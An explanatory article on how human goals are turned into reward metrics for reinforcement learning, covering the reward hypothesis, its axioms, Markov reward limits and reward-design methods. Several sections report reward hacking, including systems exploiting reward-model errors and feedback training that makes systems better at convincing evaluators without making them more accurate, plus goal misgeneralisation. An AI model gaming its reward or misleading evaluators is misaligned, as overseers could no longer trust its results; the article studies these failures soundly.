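# Specifying human values as metrics for a learning system to maximise

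## What does it mean to train a system to maximise a metric?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that it receives more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way for decades. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now use it to shape how those models answer questions and write code.

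Before training can start, somebody has to state the aim as a number. In chess this is easy, since a win can count as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Health, a good education and honest advice have no such score, so the designer picks a metric, a quantity that a program can compute from observations, and trains the system to raise it. People disagree about whether a metric can represent what people value, and the disagreement depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "goals".

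### The reinforcement learning loop

The usual account comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent is the part that learns and chooses, and everything else is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation.

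For example, a fitness assistant might be an app that reads data from its user's watch. It observes the hour, the weather, last night's sleep and the steps so far today, then either suggests a walk or stays quiet. Its reward comes afterwards and is based on what the watch records. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so the watch counts as environment even if it is sold with the app. They also place the reward calculation in the environment. The agent may know exactly how the reward is calculated; the framework assumes only that the agent cannot rewrite the calculation.

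The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. For example, on a dry weekday at noon, the assistant might suggest a walk seven times in ten. Training means changing those probabilities.

An action may pay off late, so the agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards over time, and not the next reward alone. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of waiting:

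G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the rewards are 1, 0 and 4 and the discount is 0.9, the return is 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 4) = 4.24. Working backwards gives the same figure. The return is 4 at the last step, 0 + (0.9 × 4) = 3.6 one step earlier, and 1 + (0.9 × 3.6) = 4.24 at the start. Learning algorithms use this recursion to revise their estimates after every step instead of waiting for the end.

The discount is part of what the designer asks the system to maximise. At a discount of 0.9, the reward sequence 1, 0, 4 has a higher return than 2, 2, 0 (4.24 against 3.8), but at 0.5 it has a lower one (2 against 3). Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns +1 for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discount, and ask readers why it doesn't improve. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so it gains nothing by escaping faster.

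A value function is a learned prediction of return, so "value" has no moral sense here. If the assistant's current policy, starting from a rainy Monday, leads to a return of 4.24 half the time and 2 the other half, the value of that state under that policy is 3.12. Many algorithms make an action more probable if it turns out better than predicted and less probable if it turns out worse. These methods work whatever number is used as the reward. The reward hypothesis, as Sutton and Barto call it, is the further claim that every goal can be expressed as such a number.

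### Goal, metric, reward and what the system learns

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives the example of a fitness assistant. A user asks for help to "improve my fitness", and a reward function returns some combination of heart rate, sleep duration and steps, which the user's feedback could later correct. At least four different things in this example could be called the assistant's goal.

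The intended goal is what the user wants. She wants to climb stairs without losing her breath and to be well at seventy. She also wants to avoid injuring her knee or being nagged at dinner, though she didn't think to mention either. Formal models represent the intended goal as a "true reward". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, treats it as a function that gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The function is unknown to the agent and too complex for the designer to write down exactly.

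When someone uses a fitness watch to improve their health, the metric is what the watch records: steps, hours asleep and resting heart rate. The metric overlaps with the goal but doesn't match it. An hour of cycling is good for the wearer but adds few steps, and a week in bed with a bad back might greatly increase the hours asleep.

The reward is the number that training uses, and turning a metric into a reward usually involves further choices. HeartSteps, for example, is an app that sends walking suggestions, and researchers have deployed it four times. *Did we personalize?* (2023) analyses a HeartSteps trial in people with mildly high blood pressure, in which the reward was the logarithm of the user's step count in the 30 minutes after each decision. The logarithm means that going from 30 steps to 300 raises the reward as much as going from 300 to 3,000, so extra steps count for more when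 the user would otherwise have walked little. A walk that begins forty minutes after a message falls outside the 30-minute window and adds nothing to the reward for that message. Both choices are defensible, but someone told only that the app "maximises steps" would not know about either.

The last thing to consider is what the trained assistant ends up pursuing. Training adjusts the policy without copying the reward formula into it. Saying that a system pursues something is shorthand for a pattern in its choices, especially in situations that training did not cover. Suppose the users in training walked most on sunny lunch breaks. A policy that gets people walking and a policy that gets people outdoors at noon would then earn nearly the same reward, so training would do little to select one over the other, even though the two would behave differently in an icy January.

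According to Analytics India Magazine, a DeepMind team drew these distinctions differently in 2018, separating the designer's wishes, the blueprint used to build the system, and the resulting behaviour. This scheme treats the metric and the reward as one item. The HeartSteps example suggests that separating them is worth the small added complexity.

### Judging with a metric and training on it

A clinic could compare two finished fitness apps by using a watch to count their users' steps. The watch will count some arm-waving as steps, but the comparison is still valid if this happens about equally often with both apps.

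When the assistant is trained on the same count, it tries many messages, and each message followed by a higher count becomes more likely, whatever made the count go up. If an invitation to drum along to a song raises the count by getting people to move their wrists, the assistant can come across that message during training and learn to repeat it. The watch's error no longer averages out, because training favours the messages that produce it.

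The pressure grows with the number of attempts. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day trial with up to five suggestions a day starting in the second week, or a little over 400 decisions per participant. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. A flaw that turns up once in a million attempts would probably never affect HeartSteps, but it would come up about a hundred times in a run the size of AlphaProof's, and the reward would reinforce it each time.

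This is a reason to keep some measures out of training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes describing an aim through many separate requirements, training on some and testing on others. For a self-driving car, one requirement might compare its path with human driving in ordinary traffic, and another might count collisions in rare hazards. Each requirement has a pass mark, and exceeding it on one does not make up for failing another.

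They also work out how much testing it takes to estimate how far success on the trained requirements overstates success in general. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements with ten examples each, plus the same number of examples from the requirements used in training, to give an estimate within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 95 per cent confidence. That is a lot of requirements to think up. The guarantee also holds only if the developers fix the system before the test. If they keep retraining and checking the held-out score until it rises, they are training on that score too, but more slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that choosing requirements that faithfully capture the intention remains an open problem.

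### Where the number comes from

Designers produce rewards today in roughly three ways, and often mix them.

The oldest way to specify a metric is to write a formula. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) uses HeartSteps, a working system, to show how open the choice of formula is. The reward could draw on step counts, on how people feel about exercise, or on how much they use the app. These options would train three rather different assistants, and the one rewarded for app use would probably send the most notifications. Anyone can read a formula and argue with it, but it measures only what its writer thought to include.

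An automatic verifier is a program that checks whether a finished output is correct and assigns the reward. DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, to solve problems in mathematics, science and programming. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that these problems required only such a program, not a learned model of human preference. The reward commonly includes a second term for putting the answer in a required format, so that the verifier can find it.

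*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible, since a program gives the same output the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out a drawback early in training, when a system that hardly ever produces a fully correct answer learns little from an all-or-nothing score.

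How far a verifier can be trusted depends on what it verifies. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes both checkers and test suites as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the system in training. That seems right for formal proofs, because if a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is proved. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this as the exceptional case in which metric and goal coincide. Software tests give a weaker guarantee, because even without tampering, code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

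Developers have no automatic checker for most of what people want from a chatbot. Instead they train a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements of sample answers and then scores new answers in their place. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's model trained only on rule-based rewards, got its answers right but mixed languages as it wrote, which the checker did not penalise. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore added later stages of training on good examples and on preferences between answers. A reward model can cover qualities that no one knows how to program a check for, such as clarity or tact. But it only approximates the judgements it learned from, and *What Broke & Why* warns that a system in training can find the places where the approximation fails.

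A newer variant uses an existing language model to grade outputs against written criteria. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts this as a separate kind of reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions, combines such a judge with an executable checker and gives the judge's score nine times the weight of the checker's. The checker is meant as an objective safeguard against reward hacking, which is getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose. If the two scores are combined as a plain weighted average, the safeguard is weak, because a prediction that gets full marks from the judge but fails the check still receives 90% of the maximum reward.

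### Two gaps

One gap lies between the intended goal and the metric, including any formula or model that turns the metric into reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measured this gap in an experiment where the researchers could compute both the observed return and the true return. For the agent trained without the paper's mitigation, the observed return rose above 50 while the true return stayed between −19.8 and −9.5. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true return, so the rising observed return looks like success. When humans judge a system's answers, errors in their judgment can also create this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate.

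The other gap is between the metric and what the system learns to pursue. The same report describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the agent received its reward if and only if it got the coin, so the metric was not at fault. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation, and treats it and specification gaming (another name for reward hacking) as the two sources of misalignment.

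Closing one gap does not close the other. A system can learn its metric perfectly and still serve the user badly, or it can train on a faultless metric and learn something else. The second failure is harder to notice beforehand because the right goal and the wrong one produce the same behaviour during training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states formally that, unless one assumes some link between the metric and what the system has internalised, the system's behaviour in training supports no conclusion about what it intends to do in a new situation.

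## Can what people value be expressed as one number to maximise?

Writing the intended goal as a "true reward" assumes that a single number can represent everything a person wants, even if nobody can compute it. Richard Sutton proposed this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number received over time. The expected sum is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

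Put like that, the hypothesis is hard to test. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a theorem. The paper lists five conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences and proves that a reward of the standard kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all five. The question is then whether people's values meet these conditions.

### Ranking histories

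Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the ranking must also cover lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. For example, the user of a fitness assistant might prefer a year of short daily walks to an even chance of a perfect year or a torn ligament. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the lottery it produces always ranks higher.

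The theorem covers both goals that the agent itself has and goals that a designer has. If the agent has the goal, called a subjective goal, the histories consist of the agent's own observations, and it must be able to work out the reward from them. Usually, though, a designer has the goal and a separate system does the learning. For these objective goals, the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than the system observes, and the designer passes the system a number at each step. For example, the watch won't record that the user's knee hurts, but she can lower the reward.

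Starting from a ranking of what people observe leaves out some of what they value. Many people want not to be deceived, and would still want this if they were certain never to find out. The ranking can't represent that preference, because two histories that look the same to the observer count as the same history and so must rank equally.

### Four conditions for a coherent ranking

Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

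Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Justice and mercy are a standard counterexample, which Bowling and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A judge may find a just sentence neither better nor worse than a merciful one without being indifferent between them. If the judge were indifferent, a small improvement to one option, such as an earlier hearing date, would decide the matter, and it may not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes a reward function has ruled out incomparable values, and must measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A defender of completeness can reply that the judge has to pass some sentence anyway, but a forced choice may tell us no more about the judge's values than a coin toss would.

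Transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People violate this axiom too. Suppose that on any given day the fitness user would rather skip her walk, since one walk makes no noticeable difference to her health, but she prefers a year of daily walks to a year without any. If we order possible years by how many walks she skips, from 0 to 365, she prefers each year to the one before it, yet she prefers the first to the last. Most people would want help getting out of this circle, so it matters little that a reward can't represent it. Bowling and colleagues make a similar point about the psychological experiments in which people's choices violate the axioms. They distinguish how people behave in pursuit of their goals from what those goals are.

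Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a parcel arriving an hour early, B the parcel arriving on time, and C the courier killing a cyclist. Someone who gives life absolute priority will refuse any chance of C for the sake of an hour, so no such odds exist. A designer who uses one number has to give the death a finite penalty. If that penalty is a million times the value of the hour, the system will accept any risk of death below about one in a million to deliver an hour early. But nearly everyone drives to the shops, which means accepting a tiny risk of killing somebody for a small convenience. Absolute priority may therefore describe how people talk about lives better than how they rank outcomes. Giving absolute priority to avoiding certain acts, such as torture, is more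 plausible.

Under the independence axiom, mixing both options with the same third possibility doesn't change which is better. Maurice Allais challenged this in 1953 with a pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The rest is identical in the two choices, so nobody who ignores the shared part, as the axiom requires, can have both preferences. *Three Dogmas* cites this paradox as evidence that the axiom excludes some attitudes to risk.

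Ordinary caution about money is compatible with independence. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2 million. They may get less benefit from the second million than from the first. Caring about certainty itself, over and above what each outcome is worth, does violate independence.

A ranking of lotteries that meets all four axioms has a utility function, u, which gives each history a number so that higher-ranked lotteries have higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

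### From a utility to a reward

Utility applies to whole histories, while training needs a reward at each step. We can trivially set each step's reward to the resulting change in utility, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But a step's reward may then depend on everything that has happened since the start, which no bounded system can store. The standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, so they need the fifth axiom.

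Write t for a single step and t·h for the history that begins with t and continues as h. Temporal γ-indifference says that putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The step may leave the preference as strong as before, weaken it or cancel it, but it can't reverse it, and the factor must be the same for every pair of futures. In terms of utility:

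u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. Rearranging gives the form in the theorem:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

A history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. This is the same recursion as for the return, except that the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking can be expressed this way if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. The reward is then unique apart from its unit.

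The fifth axiom excludes preferences that an earlier event, such as a promise, can reverse. Suppose someone would rather spend Saturday at the cinema than helping Ana move house. If he promised Ana on Thursday that he would help, he ought to prefer helping. The two Saturdays are the same as before, but adding the same Thursday to both has reversed their order, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. The same goes for gratitude and deserved punishment, where the right thing to do now depends on what somebody did earlier.

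### A task that no Markov reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already described simple tasks with this kind of problem. Suppose a program grades two classes, always in the same order, and can be lenient or strict with each. The head teacher would accept leniency for both or strictness for both, but regards any mixture as unfair, so the task is to take the same action in both states.

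A Markov reward scores the grading of each class separately. Say that leniency earns a in the first class and c in the second, while strictness earns b and d. The four policies then have these totals:

- lenient in both: a + c
- strict in both: b + d
- lenient then strict: a + d
- strict then lenient: b + c

The two fair totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unfair ones. If both fair policies reach the highest possible total, the unfair ones must reach it too, because neither can exceed it and together they have to match. No choice of a, b, c and d makes both fair policies better than both unfair ones. (Discounting changes the size of c and d but not the argument.)

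Abel and colleagues give the opposite two-state example, in which the system must take a different action in each state. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Equal treatment is a value of this type because it concerns how choices relate to one another, which scoring each choice in isolation does not capture.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward would make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, no reward worked for some of the sets. This happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Some cases become possible under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies earn different totals as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one.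 For instance, if the head teacher objected only to strictness in both classes, a penalty of 1 for each strict grading would do. But the looser standard doesn't help with equal treatment, because the fair totals and the unfair totals still have the same sum, so the fair ones can't all be higher.

### Giving the system a longer memory

Enlarging the state fixes the problem in the grading example. If the program's state when it grades the second class includes how it graded the first, the designer can reward it for grading both the same way. Likewise, if the state records whether a promise is outstanding, "Saturday at the cinema" becomes two different steps, which can carry different rewards. Bowling and colleagues accept this kind of fix.

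Learning gets harder as the system has to keep track of more of the past. One yes-or-no note at most doubles the number of situations it has to learn about, and ten such notes multiply it by up to 1,024. Recording everything is impractical. An app that decides five times a day whether to send a message can produce about 34 billion different sequences of decisions in a week, before counting anything the user does. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. A short summary of the past is manageable, but the designer has to know in advance which facts belong in it, and the system needs some way to detect those facts, such as whether a promise was made.

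### Several goals, risk and freedom

Skalse and Abate use a stricter test of whether a reward expresses a task. They require the reward to rank all policies in the right order, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment and might actually produce a mediocre one. If the reward only had to rank one particular fixed policy best, there would always be a reward that passed.

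They prove that a single Markov reward can represent several objectives only if it is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a tutoring program has ten hours to divide between two children, and its designer wants the worse-off child to do as well as possible. An even split gives each child five hours, while giving all the hours to one child leaves the other with none. A weighted sum assigns a fixed reward to each hour a child receives, so an even split scores the average of the two extremes. An average never exceeds the larger of two numbers, so no choice of weights makes the even split strictly best. The designer could fix this by again enlarging the state, this time to record the hours each child has had so far, and rewarding help to whichever child is behind.

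The same result excludes both strict priority among objectives and maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold, except where the objectives don't really compete. Bowling and colleagues show that thresholds also conflict with independence, using an example that fits a delivery service. Fast driving scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, careful driving scores 0 and 1, and the average safety score must not fall below zero. Always driving fast is forbidden, but tossing a coin between fast and careful is allowed, so the coin toss is the better plan. Now suppose each plan applies on half the days, with careful driving on the rest. The coin-toss plan averages 0.25 for speed. The fast plan averages 0.5 for speed and exactly zero for safety, so it is now allowed and is the better plan, which means that mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed their order.

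A designer might also want a system to avoid risk, for example by preferring a reliable 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A second reward whose total rises ever more slowly as the first total grows would produce this preference, but Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if the discount is fixed at 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. How much the next unit should count depends on how many units the system has already earned, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that. HeartSteps could take the logarithm of the steps in each half-hour because that concerns one decision at a time, but no Markov reward could have added up to the logarithm of the whole season's steps.

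This impossibility depends partly on the fixed discount. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows the discount to vary from step to step, which permits one standard kind of risk aversion. Suppose rewards come in whole units, are never negative and add up, and each unit received halves the weight of everything after it. The first unit is then worth 0.5, the second 0.25 and so on. Five certain units are worth about 0.97 and an even chance of eleven about 0.5, so the system takes the certain five.

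Other attitudes to risk require the agent to remember past payments. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first pays 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If the designer subtracts a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of whatever chance paid, so that the total is always 1, rather than always take the extra 1. The agent can follow this plan only if it remembers the first payment. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by enlarging the state.

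A variance penalty also conflicts with independence, but in this case the axiom looks right. With a penalty of 3, a guaranteed 2 ranks above a guaranteed 1, but a coin toss for 2 or nothing ranks below a coin toss for 1 or nothing, because the larger prize makes the outcome vary more. Few people would defend that preference. Showing that the axioms exclude a real human value takes a better example, such as Allais's.

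Skalse and Abate use the term "modal tasks" for tasks that depend on what the system could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point, which a system can obey without ever going back. Freedom is a human value of this type. A person who stays at home all day by choice may have exactly the same day as someone who has been locked in without knowing it. For any one known environment, a designer could list every state from which the system cannot return and penalise each one. But no single reward works in all environments, and making the list requires the detailed knowledge that learning by trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary.

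These results concern only what a reward can express, and a system can learn more than that. Skalse and Abate note that researchers have already built special-purpose algorithms for some tasks of each of the three types.

### One number or several

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim that is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis. It proposes that intelligence and its many abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to stop others stealing them. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, discovered new openings in Go although its reward depended only on who won. The paper argues that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities in a rich enough world.

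Even if maximising a reward is enough to make a system capable, that reward can still be a poor statement of what anyone wants. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss an example from *Reward is enough*, in which an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble ends up founding a corporation to collect them. They compare it to the thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips without limit, and they object to presenting such behaviour as desirable.

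Vamplew and colleagues propose a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number, or scalar, can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues agree, but reply that for some trade-offs no weights will work. Suppose three delivery policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and at least one of the extreme policies scores 5 or more, so a designer who wants the compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights.

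A more complicated formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would select the compromise. But nobody can apply that formula until the trip is over, so the system gets no reward along the way and learns slowly. It is also unclear whether the formula should apply to each trip or to the average scores. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss gives average scores of (5, 5), which is better than the compromise, although every trip scores zero on something. A system that receives both scores can be built to aim for good individual trips or good averages, while one that receives only the finished number can aim only for good individual trips.

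Vamplew and colleagues' main argument is that keeping measures separate makes it easier to adapt when preferences change. If the fitness user injures her knee, a system trained on one combined number has to be retrained on a new one, while a system that kept steps, sleep and strain separate can apply new weights to what it has already learned. It can also report the trade-offs it made. They concede that this approach generally takes more computing power and that far fewer people have worked on it.

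Silver and colleagues defend the single number by arguing that solutions for special cases, in which they include multiple objectives, rarely generalise, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues respond that one number is the special case, because it is a list of length one. They also recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that there is "no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The theorem gives this remark some support. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones, but only by violating at least one axiom. Anyone who thinks the axioms define rational preference will therefore see little gain in the extra range.

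The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In the vector approach, the system still combines the list into a single number before it acts, using a formula that someone supplied, so the disagreement is about when to combine the objectives. Combining them late has practical advantages, at least where preferences are likely to change, but the designer still has to decide how much safety to trade for saving a minute.

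### Value capture

People also replace their own values with metrics, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* reports his argument that this is a problem because the simplified metric distorts the values it replaces. Someone who buys a watch to be healthier but ends up caring about the step count instead no longer values the parts of health that the count leaves out.

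Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that distortion explains it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and people have good reason to use proxies when the real thing is too complicated to measure. A further condition must separate the harmful cases from the useful ones. He proposes that pursuing a proxy does harm when the things it omits matter so much that losing them altogether would leave people worse off than they are now.

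In his example, what matters is the sum of happiness and beauty, and resources are limited. Starting from 3 units of each, someone who maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, the same pursuit ends in the same place, and the total rises from 4 to 4.25. The proxy distorts the person's values equally in both cases and makes things worse in only one. (Why hard optimisation drives out whatever a metric omits is the subject of Goodhart's law.)

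This explains bad outcomes, but Nguyen may have more than those in mind. One remedy Neth considers is to pursue the proxy and stop when things start getting worse, which requires somebody who can still tell that they are. The watch owner who now cares only about steps would see the rising count as success, so value capture, if it goes far enough, removes the judgment this remedy depends on.

### Existing and being written down

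If someone's preferences meet all five axioms, the theorem guarantees a reward function that represents them perfectly, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing it. But the procedure takes the preferences as input, so using it requires answers to questions such as what odds would make this person indifferent between one year of her life and a gamble on two others.

Abel and colleagues' method runs quickly and reports failure when no suitable reward exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who is unsure where the system will operate may therefore have no correct reward to specify.

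Neth describes the resulting dilemma in terms of broad and narrow utility functions. A broad one covers enough features of the world to be a plausible measure of what people value, which is also why nobody can write it out. A narrow one, in money or steps, is easy to write but leaves out too much. The axioms don't help in choosing between them, since they require only that preferences be coherent, and the preferences of a system that maximised paperclips would be.

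People with coherent preferences may still be unable to express them as numbers. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to say how many dollars a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The owner may know at once which of two evenings in the kitchen went better but have no figure for either accident. Designers can try to fit a reward to such comparisons instead of asking for figures, though Neth doubts that learning someone's preferences is easier than constructing a proxy.

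## How does a designer turn a goal into a metric?

Most people who write reward functions start with a guess and adjust it until the trained system behaves acceptably. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more orderly method for non-experts. It starts with a plain-language description of the task and ends with a weighted sum of measurements.

### From objectives to measurements

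The designer first lists everything the task should achieve, then keeps asking why each item matters until there is no more basic reason to give. For a self-driving car, the list might include avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving smoothly. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. Saving time and saving money are therefore fundamental objectives, while avoiding traffic and tolls is only a means to them.

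A metric that rewards a means can go wrong when the means stops serving its end. For example, if the reward penalises tolls, a self-driving car may drive forty minutes out of its way to avoid paying a dollar. If the reward counts time and money instead, the car can pay the toll whenever the time saved is worth more than the dollar.

Next, the designer finds at least one measurable quantity, called an outcome variable, for each fundamental objective. The designer measures time as the length of the trip in seconds, cost in dollars, and comfort by a satisfaction score from the passenger. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This metric can easily miss its objective, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist may record a higher peak than one that hits him.

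They offer remedies for some common problems. If nothing measurable captures an objective, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If a variable isn't available during training, the designer can measure something that causes it. If the system could game a variable, they recommend adding others until the only way to do well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wanted. But they give no test for when the designer has added enough variables.

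### Choosing which variables to reward

The list may now contain more variables than the designer can practically measure, and some will overlap. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts the damage to the car twice.

Shi and Knox reduce the list by drawing a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. They count a variable as covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. They aim to find the selection that takes the least effort while covering everything the designer cares about.

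For example, suppose hard braking and sharp cornering are the only causes of passenger discomfort. Asking passengers for ratings costs 5 units, while measuring braking or cornering costs 1 unit each. Measuring both covers every cause of discomfort for 2 units instead of 5. Measuring only braking isn't enough, because the car could still make passengers uncomfortable by cornering sharply.

In a larger graph, a selection works if it blocks every path of arrows from a root cause to a variable the designer cares about. Finding one is like finding the cheapest set of pipes to close so that no water gets from a reservoir to a town. Computer scientists have had fast, exact methods for that problem for decades. However, the graph can't contain circles, such as the one between trip time and collisions, where hurrying causes crashes and crashes cause delays. The designer has to remove one of the arrows,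 and Shi and Knox keep the one that starts from trip time because trip time can be measured first.

The result depends on the quality of the graph. If passengers also feel sick because the cabin is stuffy, and the graph omits that cause, the algorithm will still treat discomfort as covered. Replacing an outcome with its causes can also bring back the means that the designer removed at the start. A reward that uses low speed as a proxy for few collisions specifies how the car should drive, and the car will favour crawling along an empty motorway.

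### Setting the weights

The designer now has to decide how much each variable counts. Shi and Knox add the variables up with fixed weights, so their method can't express strict priorities or thresholds. They find the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of invented trips.

Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes and dollars, and a minute is worth between nothing and $1 to the passenger. The designer asks the passenger whether she would pay $5 to save ten minutes. If she would, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to her. If she then refuses to pay $7.50 for the same ten minutes, a minute is worth between 50 and 75 cents. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. With more terms, the answers must narrow a region with more dimensions, but the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

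Each question concerns a trade-off that earlier answers left open, so the answers never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that contradictions can't reveal mistakes. If a minute is worth 40 cents to the passenger but she answers the first question incorrectly, no later answer can bring the range back below 50 cents.

The method therefore assumes that every objective has measurable stand-ins, somebody knows what causes what, a weighted sum is good enough, and people answer hypothetical questions accurately. Shi and Knox prove that their graph algorithm finds the cheapest selection, and they take the limit on the number of questions from earlier mathematics. They report no experiments, and it is still unknown whether non-experts can draw these graphs or whether systems trained on the resulting rewards behave better.

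### A car that prefers crashing to parking

A designer can check weights by hand before training anything. Take a car that earns 1 for every kilometre, where a crash ends the trip and costs 10:

- a complete 100 km trip scores 100
- a crash after 20 km scores 20 − 10 = 10
- staying parked scores 0

This reward ranks a certain crash above staying parked. Nobody intended that, but it follows from the weights.

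Raising the penalty to 10,000 fixes this ranking, since the crash now scores −9,980. But the car has to choose without knowing whether a trip will end in a crash. If a fraction q of its trips end in this crash and the rest succeed, its average score is 100(1 − q) − 9,980q. The average is zero when q is 100/10,080, or about 1 trip in 101. At any lower crash rate, driving scores higher on average than staying parked, so the designer has accepted crashes on up to about 1 trip in 101.

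The car's total score is the kilometres it drives minus 10,000 for each crash, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 10,000 kilometres between crashes. A designer who would keep the car parked unless it could average a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of a million.

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published research. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They had enough information to calculate the scores for nine of the ten. In seven of those nine, the reward was higher for a car that crashed halfway through its trip than for one that stayed parked.

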